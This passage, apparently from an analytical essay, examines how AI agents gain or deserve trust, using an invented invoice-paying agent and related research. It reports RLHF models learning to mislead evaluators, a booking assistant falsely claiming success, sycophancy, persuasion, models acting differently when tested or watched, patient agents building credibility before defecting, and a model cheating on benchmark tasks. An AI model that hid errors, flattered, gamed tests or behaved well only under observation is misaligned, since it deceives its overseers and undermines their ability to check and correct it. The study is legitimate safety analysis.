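Yu and colleagues tested the method on 21 people in a driving simulator and called the results encouraging. Their earlier experiments had found that a car scored higher when it inferred the driver's trust and took it into account when choosing a route. These experiments and the table-clearing tests are reasonable evidence that planning around trust can improve how people and machines work together on short, well-defined tasks. None of them tested whether people would accept the planning once they knew about it.

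A minimum level of trust is easier to justify than a high target, because a driver who trusts the car too little may take over when she doesn't need to, which can be dangerous. A car can meet a target of 6 out of 7 without deserving that much trust. For example, a car that copes badly with oncoming trucks could meet the target by choosing roads without trucks, and the driver would finish the journey with a high opinion of a skill she had never seen tested. A requirement based on the gap standard would prevent this if it covered each type of incident separately.

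### Why trust might count at all

The best argument for considering an action's effect on trust is that people can't delegate without trust. In an invented example, Ruth needs three minutes to check a payment, so checking all 300 payments each month takes 15 hours. If she trusts the agent enough to check only one in ten, she saves 13.5 hours a month, worth about €340 at €25 an hour. If an action destroys her trust, the firm loses that saving for as long as she checks every payment.

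Many firms may also use copies of the same agent. Suppose the copies at 10,000 firms each make a €5 error that would take €100 of staff time to correct, and each firm has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering the error if its copy hides it. A copy that considers only its own choice does better to hide the error, which saves its firm €100 for an expected loss of 34 cents. But if every copy reasons this way, at least one firm will almost certainly discover an error. If the news makes all 10,000 firms check every payment for a month, they lose €3.4 million in total, compared with the €1 million saved by hiding the errors.

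Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly argues that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people. A lie that seems justified in a single case can therefore severely damage trust in Claude later. The document also recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and treat its response as a policy for all of them.

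The argument works only if someone is likely enough to discover the error. If the chance of discovery at each firm were one in ten million, the expected loss across all the firms would be about €3,400, and hiding the error would look like the better policy. An agent that judged actions only by their effect on trust would therefore become less honest as it got better at hiding its errors. This standard is weakest for the most capable agents, whose work principals are least able to check.

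A different objection is that Ruth may be owed the truth whatever its effect on trust. She is responsible for the firm's money. If the agent hides the €5 error and nobody finds out, it has still made a decision that belonged to her. She might well have decided to ignore the error, but she had to know about it to decide. A defender of the trust standard could reply that rules of honesty exist because people need to rely on one another. That may explain why the rules exist, but an agent that breaks them whenever it expects not to be caught undermines the reliance they are supposed to protect.

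The agent may still consider effects on trust when choosing between honest actions. It can report the double payment in a way that helps Ruth judge how serious it is, or show her the scan that caused it. It can also start with small payments while she gets to know it. Each of these actions affects her trust by giving her evidence that she can judge for herself.

### What the developers' documents say

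Anthropic announced the current constitution in January 2026. The company uses the document in training, so its reasons may affect how a model behaves in cases that no rule covers. Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as described.

The constitution values honesty both as a core part of human ethics and because people will need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them. It rules out even white lies, such as praising an unwanted gift. Lying is not among its few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants the standard of honesty to work much like one. A model that followed this closely would not reconsider whether to be honest whenever a lie seemed safe.

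Parts of the document resemble the gap and disclosure standards. Anthropic wants human trust in AI to be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted", which counts against raising trust by any means available. It treats an attempt to influence someone as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable sharing how it is doing so, or if the person would be upset to find out. This is close to the disclosure standard, but it concerns the person's reaction to the influence, not specifically her trust.

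The constitution is mostly consistent with the disclosure standard on the four cases. It says Claude should take ownership of its mistakes and describes flattery as corrosive. Claude may refuse a task, but it should be open about refusing. It should not secretly withhold effort or pass off deliberately poor work as its best, which rules out the table-clearing robot's tactic unless the principal knows about it. However, Claude may sometimes keep its reasons for a refusal private, and a principal who sees only the refusal can't carry out the disclosure test herself.

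Some of the document's other appeals to trust are harder to reconcile with its case for honesty. Anthropic justifies its absolute prohibitions partly on the grounds that breaking them would damage trust in Claude or in Anthropic. A company has a commercial interest in being trusted, which can conflict with telling customers about its product's faults. Anthropic also says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. A model that valued autonomy would then have a reason to seek trust whether or not it deserved to be trusted.

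OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing for OpenAI, say it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and default behaviours, including honesty and factuality. They also introduce a set of tests for how well models follow it. Evaluators can use such tests to score a model's conduct against the guidelines without estimating how much a user trusts the model.

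People could write the same rule of honesty whether they think honesty is owed to others or only useful for keeping their trust. The difference would appear in cases where a lie could never be discovered. Researchers could give a model an error like the double payment and vary whether anyone could trace it. If the model reported the error less often when nobody could trace it, its honesty would depend at least partly on the risk of being caught.

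## Systems trained to look trustworthy

The table-clearing robot estimated a person's trust and used that estimate to plan its actions. An AI agent trained on Ruth's ratings can become good at raising her trust without doing either, because training makes highly rated behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the ratings.

### The best of 16 replies

In an invented example, the invoice agent writes 16 explanations of a late payment, and Ruth rates how much each one makes her trust the agent. The developer keeps the explanation with the highest rating. Each rating is the sum of quality (how accurate and useful the explanation is) and charm (everything else that pleases her, such as a courteous tone or agreement with her views). Quality and charm are normally distributed and independent of each other, so a charming explanation is no more likely than any other to be accurate.

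If quality and charm each have a variance of 1, the winning explanation's rating is on average 2.5 points above that of a typical one. Half of this is quality, which rises by 1.25. Now suppose Ruth is in a hurry and charm sways her much more, so that its variance is 9. The winner's rating rises by 5.6, but its quality rises by only 0.56. The general rule is

rise in quality = rise in rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of charm)

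This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Choosing by Ruth's ratings is still better than choosing at random, but a firm that took the 5.6 points as a gain in quality would overestimate the gain tenfold. Choosing from more explanations doesn't reduce this error. The top-rated of 1,000 explanations would have a rating about 10 points higher and quality about 1 point higher.

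Selecting for high ratings can also lower quality. An explanation that admits a mistake is often more accurate and less pleasant to read, so quality and charm may be negatively correlated. If the correlation is −0.5 and charm still has a variance of 9, keeping the highest-rated of 16 raises the rating by 4.7 and lowers quality by 0.33.

### From ratings to a trained model

Developers of language models select among far more than 16 replies, so they automate the rating. They have people rate a sample of replies, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores new replies, and training makes the language model more likely to produce replies like the high-scoring ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people overrate confident answers, the reward model learns to overrate them too, and the language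 model learns to sound confident.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks. In one, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also hired ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, who had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers did not tell either group whether an output came from before or after the training.

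| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements collected for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users in general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row of the table, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

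The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on tests instead of ratings. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This part of the experiment shows the effect of rewarding a model for passing its supervisor's usual checks. If Ruth always checks the supplier's name and the total, an agent trained on her approvals would learn to get those right, but its training would not reward it for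 getting the tax right.

### Users who cannot see the error

Users rate replies to their own messages, which often reveal what they are like. A model usually learns nothing about paid evaluators this way, because they judge replies to somebody else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model could do with information about the rater. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

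In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. An invoice agent trained on Ruth's ratings could learn to do the same when a bank transfer fails.

In another setting, users told the model about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions of themselves and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. With so few users affected, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) were the same as before training.

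The study used simulated users instructed to reward harmful replies, so it can't show how many real users would reward them. It does show that a small minority of such users may be enough to train a model to give harmful replies, and that the average user's experience can be a poor guide to how the model treats that minority.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

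According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

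The update also passed OpenAI's tests before release. The company tried it on a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were good, but all three measures reflect approval, so flattery could improve them just as it improved the reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the user results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

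The timing of user feedback may also have contributed. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can rate a response before they see the results of following it, as when someone gives a thumbs up to praise for a bad business plan before the business fails.

### How much people trust a flatterer

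Cheng, Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that flattery raises trust in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

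The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticized it. In another, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. In both, the group that received endorsement reported 6% to 8% more trust in the AI's competence and 6% to 9% more trust in its morals. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

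The live chats compared two biased versions of GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither was supposed to weigh the facts, so some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemned them unfairly. There was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The imagined disputes are better evidence because people trusted the flattering reply more even though the critical reply agreed with the forum's verdict.

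A 6% to 9% difference is modest, but training can exploit a small preference if it is consistent. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and a quality rating is close to what a thumbs up records. They did not seem to notice the flattery. In the live chats, they called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one.

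In the third experiment, everyone read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those who thought an AI had written the replies trusted the author less, by about 0.6 points for competence and 1.1 for morals on a scale from 0 to 7. Flattery still made both groups more certain that they were in the right, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. A low trust score is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has little influence over someone.

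### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It criticizes the flip rate, a common measure of sycophancy that counts how often a model changes its answer after the user objects.

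The rate at which a model changes its answers when a user objects, called the flip rate, can overstate the effect of the objection because models sometimes change their answers for other reasons. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers when the user objects, but also 12% when the user makes a neutral remark (invented figures). The objection then accounts for only 8 percentage points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* addresses this by pairing each exchange with a control that differs only in the user's message.

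Each of its measurements is a single request, but a principal may argue with an agent for an hour or work with it for a year. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under sustained pressure over many turns, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) is a benchmark for sycophancy that persists in personal agents. If Ruth wrongly insists that a supplier is exempt from tax and a bill-paying agent gives in, one payment is wrong. If it also saves her claim in memory, every later payment to that supplier will be wrong. OpenAI found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

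Developers can also produce sycophancy by training for something that sounds harmless, such as warmth. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a continuous measure of sycophancy, cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper on how training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This resembles the version of the invented example in which selecting for either quality or charm reduces the other.

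### Persuasion without better conduct

An AI system can gain unearned trust through flattery, and perhaps also through argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change the minds of 6,923 participants in text chats. On policy questions, the AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. In a separate experiment on donating part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

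The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

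Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and donations, not trust in an agent. Still, an agent can make many claims about its own reliability. Suppose an overpayment has lowered Ruth's trust from 0.80 to 0.62, as in the earlier Beta model example, and the agent sends her a long account of its record and new safeguards. If the account impresses her as much as twelve successful payments would, her trust returns to 0.80 before the agent has paid another invoice.

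Unlike the participants, Ruth will see some of the agent's later work and can revise her trust, which protects her. This protection is weaker if she checks fewer payments because of the agent's account.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. This does little to protect the firm, since the agent can message Ruth again at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

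The results also may not carry over to Ruth because participants were talking to strangers about questions on which they had little to lose, whereas she knows the agent and could lose her job. A direct test would give several groups the same record of payments with different explanations, then measure their trust and how many payments they checked. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence, which suggests that the explanations would make some difference.

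### Deception and selection

The agent in the invented example could have written all 16 explanations without trying to deceive Ruth. Even if it had written them at random, the most charming would still tend to win. An agent deceives intentionally only if it has the truth available and chooses a statement because it will give someone a false belief. Ruth can end up with the same misplaced trust whether or not the agent intended to deceive her.

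Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. This leaves open whether the model intended to mislead. A small model that can't work out the right answer may learn to argue well for whichever answer it gives, without any internal representation that the answer is false.

The researchers tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. They adapted a method that had been almost perfect on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. The model's activations may not have encoded that its programs were wrong, or may have encoded it in a form the method couldn't detect.

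The booking assistant is closer to deception, because it had already received the error message when it told the user that the trip was booked. Williams and colleagues also asked the model they had trained on harmful urges to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good, and it was often willing to manipulate the user to that end. But a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its reply, and the researchers suspect that training distorted the reasoning to fit the behaviour it rewarded.

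The honesty test suggested earlier varies whether anyone could trace an error. If researchers also withheld the truth from the agent in some cases, the test could help distinguish deception from ignorance. If the agent misleads its principal only when it doesn't know the truth, it needs better information. If it also misleads her when it knows the truth, and does so mainly when she can't check, deception is the more likely explanation.

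The distinction affects what the firm should do. If training happened to favour vague log entries, requiring precise ones might solve the problem. An agent that aimed to mislead Ruth would look for a way to mislead her with precise entries, or behave well only while somebody was testing it. But further training can also produce behaviour that gets round a new rule without the agent aiming at anything. When Williams and colleagues removed from the training data the conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings. It learned instead to ask users whether they really wanted to travel, which is harder to recognize as a problem.

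### Rewarding results instead of impressions

The obvious remedy in the best-of-16 example is to make charm count for less. If Ruth were better informed when she rated, and the variance of charm fell from 9 to 1, the same selection would raise quality by 1.25 instead of 0.56.

Rewarding outcomes does this most directly. Wen and colleagues tested a version of it by training models on whether their outputs were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. But the researchers had the correct answers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the outcome is known only later. A supplier may take three months to complain about a missing payment, and by then the developer may have trained two more versions of the agent. An outcome check also counts a false invoice as a success if nobody discovers it.

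When an agent's work can't be checked automatically, people could rate it again after they learn the truth. Ruth might give the agent's explanation of an overpayment 6 out of 7 when she reads it and 2 after she finds the original invoice. Training on the later rating would remove the reward for a convincing falsehood, if she finds the invoice. None of the experiments described here trained a model this way. Cheng and colleagues could have compared such ratings, because they told participants after the live chats that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance. A second trust rating at that point would have shown how much of the extra trust remained.

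### Keeping a measure out of training

Another safeguard is to judge the agent by something its training did not reward. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a measure, but the company overruled them. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings looked good.

Such a measure works only if it covers the behaviour in question. Williams and colleagues' models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even when they had learned to encourage harmful behaviour. The researchers then added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harm in the conversations about harmful urges, but they improved the standard test scores, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the remedy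 had worked.

A measure can also become a target without entering the training data. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the invoice agent and releases the one that scores best on a private honesty test. The developer has then used the test to select a version, just as it selected among the 16 explanations, so that version's score will overstate its honesty. To get an unbiased score, the developer would need to test the chosen version on new cases.

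### Paying for admissions

Training could also reward an agent for admitting errors. The simulated users in the booking experiment did the reverse, and the model learned to hide the error. The experiments described here did not test such a reward, but some arithmetic shows how hard it would be to set.

In a hypothetical scheme, an agent earns 1 point for a correct payment. It also earns 1 point for a hidden error, because the error looks like a correct payment, but if somebody discovers the error, the agent loses 4 points instead. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding an error earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5 points. The reward for admitting an error must therefore be above 0.5 for the agent to do better by admitting it than by hiding it. The reward must also be below 1, or the agent would do at least as well by making errors and admitting them as by paying correctly.

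If the chance of discovery is only 1%, hiding an error earns 0.95 points on average, so the reward for admitting one has to lie between 0.95 and 1. An agent that always confessed would then lose less than 0.05 points for each mistake and would have little reason to avoid mistakes. The firm can widen this range by raising the penalty for hidden errors or by auditing more payments. Audits also find errors that the agent doesn't know it has made.

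## How much permission a good record justifies

Suppose the invoice agent handles about 300 payments in a month without a mistake, and Ruth asks the firm to stop making her approve the large ones. The record is good evidence that the agent rarely fails, but an agent that fails on 1% of payments still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 in a row right.

If n independent tasks produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided the series has more than 30 patients. After the agent's month of 300 correct payments, the limit is 1%, so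 its record is compatible with a failure rate that would average three wrong payments a month.

The payments may also be less independent than they look. Suppose all 300 went to ten suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's invoice layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The firm then has only ten observations, and the upper limit for the share of suppliers whose invoices the agent misreads is 26%. (For so few observations the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

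### When review stops paying

Whether to stop reviewing an agent's work also depends on what reviews and failures cost. In an invented example, a software company has a coding agent that asks a developer before it runs each command. A review takes $2 of the developer's time, and a harmful command that gets through costs $1,000. Before the first task, the company considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. This is the Beta model with both counts starting at 1 and equal weights for successes and failures, so the expected failure rate after n clean tasks is 1 / (n + 2). A review is worth its price as long as

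share of failures caught × cost of a failure / (n + 2) > cost of a review

If review catches every failure, it breaks even after 498 clean tasks and is no longer worthwhile after 499. In Anthropic's study, 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. If review catches only that share of failures, it is no longer worthwhile after 67 clean tasks.

| Cost of a failure | Clean tasks needed if review catches every failure | Clean tasks needed if it catches 13.6% |
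|---|---|---|
| $50 | 24 | 2 |
| $1,000 | 499 | 67 |
| $100,000 | 49,999 | 6,799 |

At 300 tasks a month, 49,999 clean tasks would take almost 14 years, and the developer would replace the model many times before then. For failures this expensive, a clean record can't realistically justify ending a good review. Making failures cheaper is more practical. If keeping a backup for a day after every deletion cut the cost of a failure from $1,000 to $50, the agent would need 24 clean tasks instead of 499.

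The thresholds also depend on the prior. A uniform prior sets the agent's expected failure rate at one half before it has done anything, which is very pessimistic for a product somebody has chosen to buy. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use when they want to assume little, starts the counts of successes and failures at one half each and lowers the threshold from 499 to 250. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever is known. If similar agents had failed about once in 100 tasks, for example, the company could start with 99 successes and one failure, and the threshold would be 401.

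The paper also warns against using the 95% upper limit in a decision for the sake of caution, advising that "it is better to be candid than conservative." If the company treated 3/n as the expected failure rate, it would pay for perfect review until the agent had completed 1,501 clean tasks, three times as many as the uniform prior requires.

### Why poor review is an argument for better review

The threshold of 67 clean tasks seems to favour giving the agent more freedom. After that many, the expected failure rate is 1 in 69, so an unreviewed command costs the company $14.49 on average. A developer who catches 13.6% of failures saves $1.97 of that, but her review costs $2, so the company is right to stop paying for her reviews.

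But a reviewer who caught everything would save the whole $14.49, so the company should be willing to pay up to seven times as much for a review that works. The company could, for instance, show the developer which files a script would delete, or ask her about fewer commands so that she has time to read them.

The calculation also assumes that the company eventually finds out about every failure. If it learns of failures only through the developer's reviews, some of the 67 tasks without a detected failure may still have failed. The expected failure rate after those tasks is then about 10.7%, and even her poor reviews save about $14 each. The threshold goes back to 499 tasks, because missed failures weaken the record as evidence by about as much as they reduce the value of each review. Even after 499 tasks without a detected failure, the company should expect the agent to fail on about 1.5%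 of tasks, compared with 0.2% if the reviews had caught every failure.

### Friends and enemies

These calculations treat failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. An agent might instead behave well because a good record will bring it more access. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this problem for people. One person must decide whether to trust another whose motives she doesn't know. He may be a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and she can only find out which from what he does.

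An agent whose interests oppose its principal's has a reason to report accurately for a while. Each accurate report makes the principal more likely to act on the next one, so the agent can gain more from a later lie. It lies once it can gain more from a single lie than from keeping its credibility. Until then, its record may be as good as that of an agent that shares the principal's interests.

This can happen even if she thinks an enemy is unlikely. In a game with a known last round, a player gains nothing by protecting his reputation in that round. If everyone knows this, he gains nothing in the round before either, and so on back to the first. But Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's motives can make it worthwhile to build a reputation early.

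In an invented example, the firm thinks there is a 5% chance that the invoice agent has bad intentions. A good agent never fails, and a bad one completes each task cleanly with probability s. After n clean tasks,

probability of bad intent = 0.05 × sⁿ / (0.05 × sⁿ + 0.95)

If a bad agent would slip on one task in ten, 20 clean tasks cut the probability that the agent is bad from 5% to 0.6%. If it would slip on one in 100, they cut the probability only to 4.1%. If a bad agent would behave just as well as a good one, the probability stays at 5% however many tasks the agent completes.

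A mixture of careless and patient bad agents is more realistic. Suppose half of the 5% would slip on one task in ten and the other half would wait for a better opportunity. After 20 clean tasks, the probability of bad intent is 2.9%, and more clean tasks can never bring it below about 2.6%. Patient agents account for almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so a clean record makes bad intent less likely, but any that remains is probably the patient kind, which is harder to detect.

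The firm should therefore be careful about using a record of small payments to justify large ones. If it raised the agent's limit from €4,000 to €50,000, and a patient agent would misdirect the first payment of that size, a 2.6% chance of bad intent would mean an expected loss of €1,300. A longer record of paying stationery bills correctly would not reduce that expected loss. Raising the limit gradually caps the loss at each stage, but the firm would still learn little from a clean record at one stage about how a patient agent would behave at the next.

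Sobel's theory may overstate how much an AI agent plans. His players have fixed motives and think ahead, but training may only have taught an agent to behave better in situations that resemble tests. The firm would see the same clean record in both cases.

Unlike Sobel's players, the firm can also test what its agent would do with €50,000 by putting copies of it in that situation hundreds of times without risking any money. It couldn't do this with a human employee. If copies misuse the money, the firm has learned something that years of small payments might not have revealed. If they don't, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the copies thought the money was real.

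### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that it had risen during an experimental run in the training of o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run hadn't trained the model on tests of this kind.

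In a follow-up for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked more broadly at models' reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor them. Such reasoning became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, since the increase also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

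That test gave the model a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of the experimental run and the model's release, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the rate of reasoning about grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, both rates rose, and misbehaviour went from 1.7% to 10.8%.

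Newer models are good at spotting tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each of three commercial families did best. These scores measure only what models can do when asked, and a model that scores well may never consider the question otherwise. Style also affected the answers, as all the judging models found one Claude model's conversations the most like real use. Anyone comparing scores therefore has to check whose conversations were judged.

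### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

For the firm, an agent's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found some evidence of this by examining its models' internal activations during simulated audits. The evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

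A small experiment suggests that one recent model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the added line may have worked as a reminder to behave, whether or not the model cared about being tested.

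Ten mostly older models followed rules more often when told that somebody might be monitoring their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models, as Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. If an agent has a large gap, a customer who visibly monitors it during testing could greatly overestimate how often it follows rules when unmonitored.

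OpenAI found the opposite when it compared a test with real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings while coding. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use, although they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

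The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, their result means the firm can't correct a test score by assuming that agents always behave better when tested.

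A perfect score can also be weaker evidence if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the invoice agent passes 300 tests but recognises 240 of them as tests, and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 60 are evidence of its usual behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%.

### Eleven hours or 270

Anyone counting clean tasks must first decide whether a task is clean if the agent broke the rules to complete it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks for this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

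GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task disallowed. METR (2026) gives three estimates.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
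| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

How to count payments that skipped a required check depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 payments on time but skips the required delivery check for 20 of them, and none turns out to be wrong. The firm has 100 successes if it wants to know whether the agent can pay on time, but 20 failures if it wants to know whether it can leave the agent alone. Dropping the 20 payments would be the most misleading option, because it would leave a perfect record of 80 when the agent may have skipped the check on exactly the payments where it was hard to do.

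METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning alone, no record could justify more permission, so it also matters why the misconduct fell. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning. Such training could teach models to conceal their intentions, so a fall in misconduct after it would be much weaker evidence of better behaviour than the same fall without it.

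### Withdrawing access and giving it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company took access away from a model and later restored some of that access. OpenAI had built the general-purpose model, which could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company.

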